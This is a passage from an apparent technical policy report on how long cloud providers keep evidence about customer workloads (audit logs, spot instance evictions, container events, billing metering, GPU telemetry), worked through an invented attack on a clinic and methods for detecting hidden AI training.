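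### What the providers keep about connections and addresses

Providers can observe connections that their customers don't log. Azure collects flow data through its own platform, without affecting the customer's machines, and Google's sampling rate depends on the load on the physical host, which suggests that the sampling happens there. Providers therefore probably have the equipment to summarise a customer's connections even if the customer hasn't asked for a log. But AWS, Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish whether they keep summaries of individual connections from their routine network monitoring, for how long, or whether staff can search them by account.

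AWS must keep some record of who has held each address to attribute complaints. Pauley and colleagues note that AWS also labels each address with its previous holder, and lets that customer reclaim it if nobody else has taken it. The label would no longer identify the clinic's attacker once the next customer had also given up the address. None of the three providers appears to publish how much further back its records go, although India's rules require cloud providers to keep a record of the addresses they allot.

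Storage costs are unlikely to limit this history. Pauley and colleagues put the turnover in the largest cloud regions at no more than a few thousand addresses a second. At 3,000 a second and 100 bytes per assignment, a region would generate about 26 GB a day, or 10.4 TB over 400 days. Storing that would cost about $311 a month at the price assumed above. Backups and a searchable index would multiply that cost several times. The flow log of the busy 1,000-machine cluster would take up as much space in six days.

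If the provider in the clinic's invented case had kept records of its address assignments for 400 days instead of 30, the longest workable discovery delay would have risen from 25 days to 55, because the 60-day audit log would then have been the limit.

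## Spot instances, containers and serverless jobs: what disappears and what remains

Suppose the provider's address history links the clinic's complaint to an instance that ran for ten minutes and ended weeks ago. The instance number still leads to an account, because the launch entry remains after the machine is gone. How much evidence of the program's activity survives depends on whether the customer rented a whole machine, ran a container on one, or gave the provider code to run.

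### How spot instances end

Spot instances are spare machines that providers sell at a discount but can take back at any time. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* lists discounts of up to 91%. A spot instance is otherwise an ordinary virtual machine with its own identifier and disks. The three large providers differ in how they end spot instances.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 minutes | None by default; 120 seconds as a preview option | Up to 30 seconds, if the customer opts in |
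| Time to shut down | Within the warning | Up to 30 seconds | Within the warning |
| What the provider does | Terminates, stops or hibernates the machine, as the customer chose | Stops it by default, or deletes it | Stops it by default, or deletes it and its disks |
| Maximum lifetime | None | None; 24 hours for the older "preemptible" type | None stated |

None of the warnings is certain to arrive. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* describes them as best effort, and AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* adds that an interruption may come before the warning. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* doesn't guarantee a warning either, and says Azure may also evict a machine when its price rises above the customer's maximum. The 24-hour limit in Google Cloud's *Create and use preemptible VMs* restarts whenever the customer starts the machine again, so one identifier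 can cover several days despite the limit.

In practice, a spot machine lasts until enough other customers want the same hardware. *SkyServe* (2024), which describes a system for running AI models on spot machines, cites AWS figures that put the chance of interruption above 20% for GPU machines and below 5% for machines without GPUs. In *Bamboo* (2022), Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues tried to keep 64 GPU machines running on AWS for 24 hours, using an autoscaling group, which requests a replacement whenever a machine disappears. AWS took machines back on 127 occasions, usually many at once. On 120 of them, all the machines taken were in the same availability zone (one or more data centres that share a pool of capacity). These traces are from 2022 and cover only a few GPU types. Google describes preemption (taking a machine back) as generally unlikely, though it varies by day and zone.

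When AWS terminates an instance, it erases the memory, including the list of running processes and their open connections. It also erases the instance store, the disks inside the host computer. According to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*, every block of the instance store is cryptographically erased whenever an instance stops, hibernates or terminates. Saving an image of the machine beforehand may not help, because the usual kind of image leaves out the instance store. An investigator who copied a live training machine this way could miss the fast local disk that held its working files.

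The operating system and its logs normally sit on a network disk called the root volume. AWS's *How instance termination works* says that AWS deletes this volume by default when an instance is terminated. By default, AWS also deletes extra disks that the customer attached at launch from the command line, but it keeps those attached at launch through the web console. A script that launches dozens of machines will therefore tend to leave no disks behind, whereas somebody who set up a single machine by hand may leave one that AWS still bills for.

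Google Cloud and Azure leave investigators more evidence by default. They stop the machine and keep its network disks, so local logs may still be readable weeks later. But the customer pays for that storage and so has a reason to delete it. AWS also leaves more evidence if the customer chooses hibernation, because it writes the contents of memory to the root volume before stopping the machine.

### Records of the interruption

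An AWS customer can see a terminated instance in the list of machines for about an hour. During that time, the status of the original spot request gives more detail about why the instance was interrupted, according to AWS's *Find interrupted Spot Instances*. After that, the customer can check the audit log, CloudTrail. AWS (2016) announced that CloudTrail would record the launch and termination of spot instances as it does for other machines.

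AWS's *Determine whether Amazon EC2 terminated a Spot Instance* explains that a `BidEvictedEvent` log entry means AWS took the machine back, and a `TerminateInstances` entry means a user ended it. The sample eviction entry contains the account number, the instance number and the time to the second. It lists the name of AWS's own service instead of a caller's internet address because no customer made the request. The entry therefore identifies the account but does not help find the person who used it.

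If a machine disappeared three minutes after the last password guess, an investigator might wrongly suspect the customer of destroying evidence. A `BidEvictedEvent` would show that AWS had taken the machine back because it needed the capacity.

Google logs a preemption as `compute.instances.preempted`, with the machine's name, its numeric identifier and the time. It keeps this entry, a system event, for 400 days. The numeric identifier distinguishes machines that had the same name, since a customer can delete a machine and give its name to a new one. Google doesn't let customers see why it preempted a particular machine.

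The two-minute warning leaves a weaker trace. AWS posts one copy where it can be read only from inside the machine, and that copy disappears with the machine. AWS also sends the warning as a message containing the account and instance numbers, which lasts only if the customer has set up a rule to save such messages.

Billing records can also miss the compute use of a very short-lived machine. Google doesn't charge for the use of a spot machine that it preempts within a minute of creating it, so the machine would have a creation entry in the audit log but might have no compute charge on the bill.

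### A training run on 64 spot machines

Training a large model on spot machines means planning for interruptions. Chakravertty and Ravvan (2026), in *Argus*, give the standard formula. If each of N machines has a probability p of interruption in some interval, the chance that at least one is interrupted is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 5% probability, this is about 56% for 16 machines and about 96% for 64. Since the machines usually work in step, losing one can halt them all.

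Training programs deal with interruptions by saving checkpoints, which are files containing the model's parameters and whatever else the program needs to resume. After an interruption, the program resumes from the last checkpoint and loses any work done since, as *Parcae* (2024) notes of several existing systems.

In a hypothetical case, a customer trains a model for one week on 64 AWS spot machines with 8 GPUs each. AWS takes back every machine five times, and an autoscaling group replaces it each time. Each replacement is a new instance with its own ID, so the run uses 64 × 6 = 384 instance IDs. Each instance lasts 28 hours on average, an interruption rate of about 3% per machine per hour. Real runs could have many more replacements. Microsoft uses 10% an hour as an example when explaining its eviction rates, which would mean over 1,000 replacements in the week. If AWS had taken back only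 two machines at each of the 127 moments that Thorpe and colleagues recorded, their cluster would have used 318 instance IDs in a day.

Each of these machines looks unremarkable on its own, accounting on average for 224 of the run's 86,016 GPU-hours. An investigator has to connect them to see the whole run, and there are several ways to do this.

The account number is the most reliable link between the machines. Every launch and eviction entry includes it, so a complaint about any one of the 384 machines leads to an account whose event history lists the others, if the investigator searches the right Region. The group that requested the replacements is another link. All its machines start from the same settings, so their launch entries should show the same machine type and disk image.

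Timing helps separate the run from the customer's other work. The run would have 320 evictions, each soon followed by a launch, and never more than 64 machines at once. Separate jobs would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Checkpoints link the machines that worked on the same job. A replacement can continue the work only if it can read the files its predecessor saved, so those files must be stored outside both machines, usually in the provider's storage service. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) gives the checkpoint size for Llama-2 13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, as 180 GB. That is about 14 bytes per parameter, because the file holds the training algorithm's working data as well as the model. An investigator who finds a series of 180 GB files can therefore estimate the model's size without opening them, but only if they know the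 format, since the parameters alone would take up about 26 GB at two bytes each.

Checkpoints last as long as the customer keeps them. Saving one every hour for a week would take up 30 TB, so many customers would keep only the latest few. If the customer had switched on data events, these would also record saves of files the customer later deleted.

Machine-hours can also overstate how much training took place. When Thorpe and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, on 64 spot machines with ordinary checkpoints, restarting and repeating lost work took 77% of the time. If the invented run were as inefficient, only about 20,000 of its 86,016 GPU-hours would have advanced the model. The full 86,016 is still a valid upper limit on the training done.

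### How replacement affects the audit log

Because the machines are replaced often, a machine's launch entry is still recent when harm occurs. In the spot run, a typical machine has been running for about a day by then, so L, the time from launch to harm, is about one day. With a 90-day log and five days needed to preserve it, the investigator could start as late as 84 days after the harm.

If logs were kept for 90 days and a run lasted 100, the entry showing which user created the autoscaling group at the start would expire ten days before the run ended.

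The log entries for a run also expire gradually. Suppose the investigator in the one-week example searches AWS's event history 94 days after the run began. Only entries from the run's last three days remain. They would list the 64 machines running at the start of those three days and about 137 replacements, or roughly 200 of the run's 384 machines. Nothing in those entries would show that the run had lasted longer, so the investigator would have the right account but could badly underestimate the workload.

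The number of instance identifiers also depends on the provider. On Google Cloud, a customer who keeps the default setting can restart a stopped spot machine, with the same identity and network disks, as often as capacity allows. The same week of training might then leave 64 identifiers and several hundred stops and starts, so counting instances would make the AWS run look six times larger.

### Containers

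A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Customers who run many containers generally use Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes them across a group of instances called nodes. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, which often contain just one.

The provider's audit log records the node's launch, but the customer's scheduler decides what runs on it. A node may stay up for months and host thousands of containers under the same instance number. If the attack on the clinic came from one of 30 containers on a node, the provider could trace 203.0.113.40 to the node and the account. Finding the right container would require records from inside the cluster.

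Kubernetes produces events, which are short notices that, for example, a node has started a container or failed to download one. By default it deletes them after an hour. The attack on the clinic ended at 03:40 on 3 March, so unless the customer copied the events elsewhere, they were gone by about 04:40, more than three weeks before the administrator read her logs.

Sysdig, which sells container security software, reported in 2023 that 72% of the containers it monitored ran for less than five minutes. Its customers may not be typical, and the figure counts containers, not computing time. A cluster could run one training job for a month alongside thousands of brief maintenance tasks, and nearly all of its containers would still be short-lived.

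When a container ends, its memory, its process list and any files it wrote to its own temporary layer disappear. Kubernetes keeps a container's output on the node's disk and deletes it along with the pod, so the output is lost unless the customer has arranged to send a copy elsewhere. The container's image, the template from which Kubernetes started it, usually survives in a separate store called a registry. The image can show which program the customer meant to run, but not what someone did with the program after it started.

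The best record of who started the container is the log of requests to the Kubernetes interface. By default, Google's managed Kubernetes service writes any request that changes something to the Admin Activity log. AWS customers have to switch on the equivalent log, and Azure customers have to create a diagnostic setting to collect theirs. A Google customer may therefore still be able to look up the request ten months later, while an AWS or Azure customer who kept the defaults may never have had a record of it. As with automatic scaling, the request often comes from software carrying out a person's earlier instruction, which has its own log entry.

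A test by Chakravertty and Ravvan shows how a workload can move between machines. They trained a small image-recognition model in a container on AWS spot machines. At 12:26:18 the cluster's software received a warning that AWS was about to reclaim the machine. One second later it sent the container a stop signal, and the training program saved a 3.8 MB checkpoint to AWS's storage service. About 75 seconds after the machine was emptied, a new container on another machine resumed training from the checkpoint.

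If a cluster restarts a training container on another node that was already running, the training moves from one instance to another without a new launch. The AWS audit log would show both instances in the same account, but not that the training moved between them. Evidence of the move would be in the cluster's records and in the checkpoint that the first container wrote and the second read.

The researchers in this test sent an artificial warning in AWS's format, and the cluster's software could not tell it from a real one. A cluster log that records an interruption is therefore weak evidence that AWS reclaimed the machine, and an investigator should check it against AWS's own eviction entry.

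### Serverless jobs

To run a serverless job, the customer uploads code, usually called a function, and the provider runs it when a request arrives or a timer goes off. The customer never launches an instance. The provider starts an isolated environment on its own machines, may reuse it for later requests, and then discards it.

*Serverless in the Wild* (2020), by Mohammad Shahrad and colleagues, analysed two weeks of 2019 activity on Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless service. Half of the functions ran for less than a second on average, and 90% never took more than a minute. The mix of work may be different now, because the data predate today's AI services. Lambda, AWS's equivalent, stops any single run after 15 minutes. A short run is weak evidence of a small workload, because a customer can start a function thousands of times or run many copies at once.

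When the provider discards the environment, its memory and temporary files disappear, so an investigator who starts weeks later will not find them. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026), a preprint on preserving evidence in cloud systems, points out that decrypted data, passwords and encryption keys may be in memory for only one run.

In one respect, though, a serverless job leaves better evidence than a rented machine, because the provider stores the function's code so that it can run it again. An authorized investigator can see that code unless the customer has deleted or replaced the function. AWS's audit log records the upload as an ordinary management event, with the account number and the user.

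Individual runs leave less evidence. AWS treats each run of a Lambda function as a data event, so its event history doesn't include it. Lambda normally sends whatever the program prints to CloudWatch Logs, where it stays unless the customer deletes it or sets an expiry date. But the customer controls what the program prints, and a password-guessing program might print nothing.

Tracing the address is also harder. Unless the customer connects a Lambda function to a private network, its traffic leaves through a network that AWS runs for the service. The customer has no network interface there, so they can't create a flow log. If the clinic's attacker had used a function this way, the address would lead to AWS's own service rather than a customer instance, and only AWS could work out which function had been using it at 02:10.

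### When the customer runs code for other people

Many companies rent cloud machines to run their users' code. Some host websites or data-analysis notebooks. Others offer code sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs written by users or by AI models working for them. The cloud provider sees only the company's account. A company with 50,000 users could be running their code on a few hundred instances, all under the same account number.

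In such a case, the provider can correctly identify who rented the machine, but the clinic still won't know who attacked it. The platform has to use its own records to work out which sandbox made the connections and which user controlled that sandbox.

This adds links to the chain, and the investigator can't start on them until the provider has named the platform. Let A be the time it takes to learn which platform rented the machine, and let P now be the time needed to get the platform to preserve its logs. A platform record with retention window R helps only if

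D + A + P ≤ R.

In the clinic's case, D is 24 days. If A and P are 5 days each, the platform's records must last 34 days. The windows in this table are invented.

| What the investigator must establish | Who has the record | Window | Needed until | Still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account rented the instance | Provider | 90 days | Day 29 | Yes |
| Which sandbox made the connections | Platform | 30 days | Day 34 | No |
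| Which user owned the sandbox | Platform | 365 days | Day 34 | Yes |

The platform's operator still knows who all its users were but can't tell which one ran the workload. If 40 sandboxes shared the instance and its address at the time, there are at least 40 candidates.

A cooperative platform could save the evidence earlier. If AWS forwarded the complaint at once, the platform might learn of the attack on day 25 and have five days to copy its connection log before it expired. This depends on the platform keeping such a log and somebody reading the complaint promptly.

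The platform's sign-in and permission records may be more useful than its network records. Srinivasan and Paramadilok designed a standard record of who did what, to which resource and under which rule, and checked how much of it existing logs could fill in. Across five public datasets, identity logs filled 64–75% of the record, and network logs filled 18–30%. They didn't test whether an investigator could have reconstructed an incident from the fields the logs contained.

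A provider could stop an attack by suspending the platform's account, but that would cut off every user of the platform. The provider therefore has good reason to ask the platform to find the sandbox responsible, which takes time if the platform has to search its logs by hand.

### Research on evidence that disappears

*Cloud Forensics* (Zawoad and Hasan, 2013) describes an attacker who rents hundreds of virtual machines, uses them to overwhelm a website with traffic, and then erases the traces by switching them off. Police could seize the computer in a traditional case, but in the cloud a physical disk may hold data from many unrelated customers, and investigators depend on the provider to collect the evidence. That dependence grows as customers control less of the system. A customer who rents a whole machine can copy its disk, but one who uses finished software over the internet can usually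 only ask the provider for logs.

The researcher Dominik Birk warned that the owner of a machine may falsely claim that an intruder was using it.

*A Review of Technical Problems when Conducting an Investigation* (2015) collected the remedies that researchers had proposed by then. One was for customers to copy volatile data continuously to permanent storage, though the provider would have to do the copying if the customer were the suspect. Another was to take regular snapshots of machines to reconstruct the order of events. The review described only one tool, FROST, as tried in real conditions. FROST added evidence collection to OpenStack, a free software package for running a cloud, so that investigators could collect request logs and virtual disks without the provider's staff handling them.

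In 2020 NIST, the US standards institute, published a list of cloud forensic challenges in nine groups, including data collection, anti-forensics, legal questions and training. Much of the work since then has focused on speed, because cloud defense systems now often shut down suspicious containers automatically.

Srinivasan and Paramadilok placed a piece of evidence in a container's memory and tested whether they could copy the memory before the container ended. Copying 256 MiB took about 65 milliseconds, while an immediate kill took about 9. They lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials when they started the copy and the kill together, and kept it in all 1,000 when they held back the kill until the copy was complete. In their comparison of methods, holding back the kill delayed it by 0.14 seconds.

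They also tested regular snapshots, the remedy the 2015 review had favoured. In 200 trials, the snapshots always captured evidence that stayed in memory for a long time and always missed evidence that appeared only briefly. Taking a snapshot every two seconds also paused the container for 4.9% of the time. Copying the memory before the shutdown captured the brief evidence in all 200 trials.

Giving the container time to shut down can achieve much the same thing. When it had one second to finish, the memory copy was always complete before the container stopped. Ordinary Kubernetes shutdowns include a grace period, so memory need not be lost if something is ready to copy it. The method fails if the program ends itself, which an intruder who has finished the job would probably make it do.

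It might also be too slow for the largest machines. At the speed measured for 256 MiB, copying 640 GB of memory would take more than two and a half minutes, longer than the warning AWS gives before interrupting a spot instance.

Storing the copies is also difficult. Srinivasan and Paramadilok modelled a system that makes 500 access decisions a second. Copying memory for every decision would take up about 352 petabytes. Their design copies memory only for a few high-risk events and keeps those copies for 30 days. It also keeps a short record of every decision for a year. Together, the copies and records take up about 46 terabytes. With 30-day retention, a memory copy from the clinic attacker's container would have lasted one day longer than the investigator needed. But the copy would exist only if a detector had flagged the container while it was running on the night of 3 March.

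## Records the provider keeps whatever the customer chooses

Cloud providers charge by the hour or the second, so they must know which account used which machines and for how long. Customers can't switch this metering off. If the bill for a machine is still on file, it shouldn't matter that the customer's flow log expired after 14 days or that a container lasted four minutes.

Providers keep some records whatever the customer chooses, some of them for years. Whether a record is enough to trace a past workload to its account depends on how detailed it is and on what the investigator already knows.

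### What providers collect

Heim and colleagues offer the best support for this reply. They rate record keeping as "highly feasible" because providers already collect a wide range of data to bill customers, market new services, keep machines running, catch fraud and meet legal obligations. They sort the data into five kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it can help establish |
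|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Billing data | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Type and amount of computing |
| Cluster data | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, to monitor the service's health | Type and amount of computing |
| Machine data | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some do | Type and amount of computing |
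| Workload data | Code, training data, training settings | No, by design | Details such as which data a model learned from |

The rating concerns whether providers can collect and store these records. Heim and colleagues say only that providers keep them as long as regulations or business needs require, so an investigator has to look for the actual retention periods in each provider's documentation.

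### Usage metering

A provider calculates a bill from rows of metering data. According to Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export*, each row contains the billing account, the project, the kind of resource, the amount used, the location and an hourly window. For a virtual machine, the row also contains the machine's name and a unique identifier.

An hourly window is too coarse to place a short-lived machine at an exact time. If a machine ran for ten minutes between 02:00 and 03:00, the row would show ten minutes of use but not which ten.

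AWS can also report usage by the hour and by individual resource. But AWS's *Line item details* says the column for resource IDs appears only if the customer asks for it, and is blank for data transfers and API requests. The report would therefore show how much data an account sent, but that column wouldn't show which machine sent it.

Unless the customer turns on a cost breakdown by container, both companies' bills for a Kubernetes cluster identify the nodes but not the containers on them. With the breakdown on, Google's billing rows can include the name the customer gave the Kubernetes workload.

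Microsoft gives the clearest retention period. Its *Understand Cost Management data* says Azure keeps cost and usage data for at least seven years, including data on resources and subscriptions that no longer exist. The data leaves out services Microsoft doesn't bill for, such as free-tier resources, so a missing record doesn't prove nothing ran.

Google publishes no retention period specifically for metering rows, the hourly records of individual machines. Google Cloud's *cloud privacy notice* says the company keeps most of the personal information it collects in running the service for up to 180 days, and payment records, including billing information, typically for at least five years. If metering rows count as billing information, the row for the night of 3 March would last for years. Under the 180-day limit, it would be gone by 30 August.

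AWS gives no fixed retention period. Its *Privacy Notice* (2025) says it keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require, including tax and accounting. Customers can probably see much less than AWS holds. By default, AWS shows them up to 14 months of daily and monthly costs. They can opt in to 38 months of monthly figures, but AWS's *Configuring multi-year and granular data* says that hourly and resource-level detail covers only the past 14 days. When the clinic's administrator opened her logs on 27 March, the account holder could no longer see that detail.

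AWS can restore some billing data that customers no longer see. AWS's *Troubleshooting Cost and Usage Reports*, written for its China regions, covers customers who want to add past data to a report after changing its settings. In *extract billing report*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site, an AWS data architect says he believes customers can request data as far back as 2015, but he doesn't say whether data that old would list individual instances.

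Google's customers face a similar limit, because an export reaches back no further than the start of the month before they switch it on. If the account holder in the clinic's case had switched it on during March, it could have covered the attack. An export switched on in May would have missed the attack, and the investigator would have had to ask Google for its own copy of the records.

### Invoices, payments and sign-up details

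An invoice adds up a month's charges. It may show that an account rented machines in March, but it won't show that a particular machine was running at a particular hour. But tax and accounting rules give the provider a reason to keep it. AWS says in the European section of its notice that it may keep invoices and contact details after a customer closes an account, though it doesn't say for how long.

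AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* define account information as what a customer supplies when creating or running an account, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing details. When a customer changes any of this, AWS usually keeps the earlier version. An investigator may therefore be able to recover the name and phone number the account had at the time of an attack, even if someone changed them afterwards, though these earlier details may also be false.

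If a company buys Google's services through a reseller, Google's rows show the number of the reseller's subaccount for that customer. Google can identify the reseller at once, but it may have to get the customer's name from the reseller.

### Placement, hardware readings and abuse files

A provider has to know which physical computer is running each instance, or it couldn't start, stop or repair anything. A history of these placements would show who was using a given computer on a given night. AWS, Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish how long they keep such a history. Google says it records "resource identifiers and attributes", but doesn't say whether those include the physical host.

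Placement records matter most for interpreting hardware readings. A sensor measures the power drawn by a computer or chip but does not record which customer was renting it. Suppose a provider kept power readings for a year and placement records for 30 days. Once the placement records for 3 March were deleted, the provider could still tell how hard each chip had worked that day, but not which customer had been renting it.

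In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such readings to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. How long they keep them is less clear. Google's 180-day limit covers operational status, crash reports and performance measurements only where they count as personal information, so readings from a rack of machines may follow a different schedule. AWS's notice gives no retention period for such readings.

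Support and abuse files can outlast routine technical records. Google Cloud says it may keep data for more than a year to prevent fraud and investigate violations, and that this data usually includes IP addresses, device identifiers and usage logs when it has reason to suspect abuse. AWS may also keep records of misuse, and of its communications with the customer, after an account closes.

These files usually exist because somebody was already suspicious. If another victim had complained about the same machine on 5 March, the provider might have preserved its logs that day, and they would still exist when the clinic complained on 27 March. The clinic's own complaint could save only what had survived until then. A support file can also contain information that no sensor records, since a customer who asked for help with a failing training job may have described the job in the request.

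| Record | Finest detail | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | Account, resource and hour | Azure: at least 7 years. Google: unclear, 180 days or 5 years. AWS: none |
| Invoices and payments | Account and month | Google: typically at least 5 years. AWS: none |
| Sign-up details | Person or company | AWS: none. Google: none specific to them |
| Machine placement | Instance and physical computer | Apparently none from any of the three |
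| Hardware readings | Machine or chip | Google: up to 180 days if personal information. AWS: none |
| Support and abuse files | Account, IP address, device | Google: can exceed a year for abuse. AWS: none |

### Starting from a known instance

Suppose police seize a laptop in June of the following year and find the number of the instance that attacked the clinic. The launch entry has expired on all three clouds, since even Google's 400-day retention period ended in April. Billing records may still show the account. Azure's should, given the seven-year minimum. Google's will if the metering rows follow the five-year rule, and AWS's probably will, though AWS makes no public commitment.

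Billing records link a machine's unique instance number to an account, and the customer can't alter them. They also show what hardware the customer rented and for roughly how long.

The bill can't show whether the customer or an intruder launched the machine, and the audit log, which might have shown this, has expired.

### Starting from an address and a time

The clinic had only an internet address, 203.0.113.40, and a time, with no instance number. Google's published billing fields locate usage by region and zone, not by internet address. A provider therefore has to use its address history to find which instance had the address before it can look up the attacker in its metering data. If that history has expired, the billing data can only narrow the search to a list of candidates.

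Comparing several incidents can shorten the list of candidate accounts. Suppose the same attacker struck five clinics on five different nights, and 40,000 accounts were running machines in the right region on one of those nights, 3 March. Looking for accounts active on all five nights wouldn't shorten the list much, because most businesses that run websites leave their machines on around the clock.

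A better method is to look for accounts that started a machine shortly before each attack and shut it down shortly afterwards. If each innocent account had a 5% chance of doing so by coincidence on any one night, the expected number of innocent matches would be about 100 for two nights and about 0.01 for all five. The real number would be higher, because these coincidences aren't independent. A company that starts a machine at 02:00 every night to make backups would match every time.

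This search also fails if the attacker used one long-running machine throughout. The billing data doesn't connect any account to the clinics, so even a single match would only be a reason to examine that account more closely.

### Finding a record among everyone else's

That search works only if staff can query every customer's usage at once. Providers' documented tools are for customers, who can see only their own usage. Google's export, for example, writes a separate table for each billing account. Providers must have broader tools for producing bills, but they don't appear to publish how quickly an abuse team can use them.

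The amount of data shouldn't be the main obstacle. Suppose a provider has 10 million instances running at any time and writes one 200-byte row per instance per hour. That makes 48 GB a day, or about 123 TB over seven years. A search for everything that ran during one hour would read only 2 GB. A search for one instance number without a date could read all 123 TB, unless the provider indexes instance numbers.

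Access and organisation are more likely to cause delays. Google Cloud says it restricts this data to staff who need it for their work. This protects customers, but an abuse investigator may have to ask a billing team for the data. Old records can also be slower to retrieve. Microsoft offers customers the latest 13 months through its web portal, while anything older requires a programming interface.

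An investigator can lose evidence during a slow search, even a successful one, because other records keep expiring. In the clinic's case, suppose the customer had a flow log with a 30-day window, and the provider took ten days after the complaint to identify the account. The provider would have the name on day 34, four days after the customer's record of the connections had expired.

### Starting from a description of the work

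Suppose a whistleblower reports that somebody used a cloud provider last autumn to train a model on stolen medical scans, but gives no IP address or instance number. The provider would have to search by type of workload.

Billing data is useful if the job was very large. Heim and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to classify a workload is by the hardware the customer requested. They say that in 2024, a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network made large-scale training much more likely.

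Metering data would rule out nearly every customer as the source of a training run of 10^26 operations. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second while training, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, the run would need about 69 million GPU-hours, which is about 32,000 GPUs working for 90 days. A customer with 1,000 GPUs over the same period could have done at most about 3% of it.

Training a model on medical scans might take eight GPUs for a week, and thousands of accounts may have rented that much. Machine names and labels could help narrow the search. AWS excludes resource identifiers and metadata tags (labels that customers attach to their machines) from its definition of customer content, and Google's billing rows include labels. If a customer had called a machine "scan-training", a text search might find it, but many of the names customers choose mean nothing to an outsider.

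Hardware readings could narrow the list by distinguishing training from other work. Heim and colleagues expect the largest training runs to use their accelerators at a fairly constant rate. Use should be less steady when a model is serving the public, since the number of requests rises and falls.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine basic measurements a second that NVIDIA's GPUs report without slowing down the job, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and included training, serving models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy without access to any code or data. It was less accurate when a job had been set up to resemble another kind of work.

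Even at that accuracy, a provider searching its whole customer base would get many false leads. The classifier correctly flagged 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If a provider applied it to 100,000 past jobs, of which 5,000 were training, it would flag about 4,950 training jobs and 2,900 others, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would not be training. The classifier also would not identify which of the 4,950 training jobs had used stolen scans.

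The classifier also needs readings from the time of the job, and cost is a weak reason not to keep them. Nine readings a second at four bytes each come to about 3 MB per GPU per day. For 100,000 GPUs, a year of readings would take up about 114 TB and cost about $3,400 a month at a storage price of $0.03 per gigabyte. A provider could store much less, because five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as thirty.

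Measurements from outside the chip are harder to keep. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU 10 million times a second. A classifier used the measurements to distinguish training, serving a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered before. At two bytes per measurement, a day of this data for one GPU would be 1.7 TB. Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz, so a provider could sample far less often, but it would still need to have installed the probes before the job ran.

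Power readings from larger groups of machines are cheaper to collect and easier to find in existing records. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of language models in cloud data centres, where training left only about 3% of the power supply spare because the machines peaked together. Serving models left about 21%. Those figures describe clusters devoted to one kind of work, and readings from a mixed cluster would be harder to interpret.

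The evidence is weaker at the scale of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated power data for lack of real measurements. Even if the method works on a real building, a single meter measures only the combined power use of every customer inside. It might show that someone was training a large model there last autumn, but the provider would need its billing and placement records to identify the customer.

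### Machines with encrypted memory

A provider may be unable to read some evidence about a workload even while the job is running. In confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, so the provider's staff and software can't read it. If the provider copied the machine's memory during an attack, it couldn't decrypt the copy.

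Encryption would also hinder one proposed method of recognising training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching for repeated changes to a model's parameters in memory, since training updates them and serving a model doesn't. A monitor outside the protected area couldn't read the parameters, so it would have to run inside. The report estimates that the method could be ready in less than three years. The precision of the numbers in a calculation is a simpler clue, but the report describes it as doubtful because developers have trained large models with the low-precision formats often associated with serving them.

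The provider can meter a machine, place it on a host and measure its power at the supply without reading its memory. It could therefore name the account behind a machine with encrypted memory as easily as any other, and might still recognise training from its power draw.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more development, the same technology could also let customers prove particular facts about a workload, such as the kind of data it used, without revealing the data. Such a proof would help with a past workload only if the customer had created it at the time and somebody had kept it. Whoever trained on the stolen scans would probably not have done so. But an innocent customer among the thousands who rented eight GPUs that autumn could use one to show that its model had learned from something else, and the provider could rule out that account without seeing its files.

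## How long discovery takes, and what past investigations could reconstruct

The clinic's administrator noticed the attack after 24 days, a delay invented for the example. Measured delays come mostly from firms that investigate break-ins. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, carried out in 2025. The median "dwell time", meaning how long an intruder had been in a network before anyone noticed, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

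The median time to discovery was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false names. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives its operators hidden access to a network, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. An article on longform.social about the same report gives a median of 9 days when the victim's own staff found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider told them. All these figures come from one firm's caseload.

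Victims found the evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%, usually to demand money. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and ask for payment, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time. Extortionists have to make contact to get paid, so the records are often still recent at that point, but spies and people who steal computing power have no such reason to reveal themselves.

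Dwell time differs from the discovery delay D because it starts when the intruder arrives, while investigators can also trace later actions. Someone who stayed for 122 days probably connected during the last week too, and those records are recent, so a long dwell time mostly hides how the intrusion began. Dwell time also stops at detection, when nobody may yet be looking for the machine behind the attack. Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true delays are probably longer.

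The figures also concern break-ins to organisations' networks. Nobody appears to publish comparable figures for other misuse of rented machines, such as training a model on stolen data, where there may be no victim with logs to check.

### Four discovery dates against the default windows

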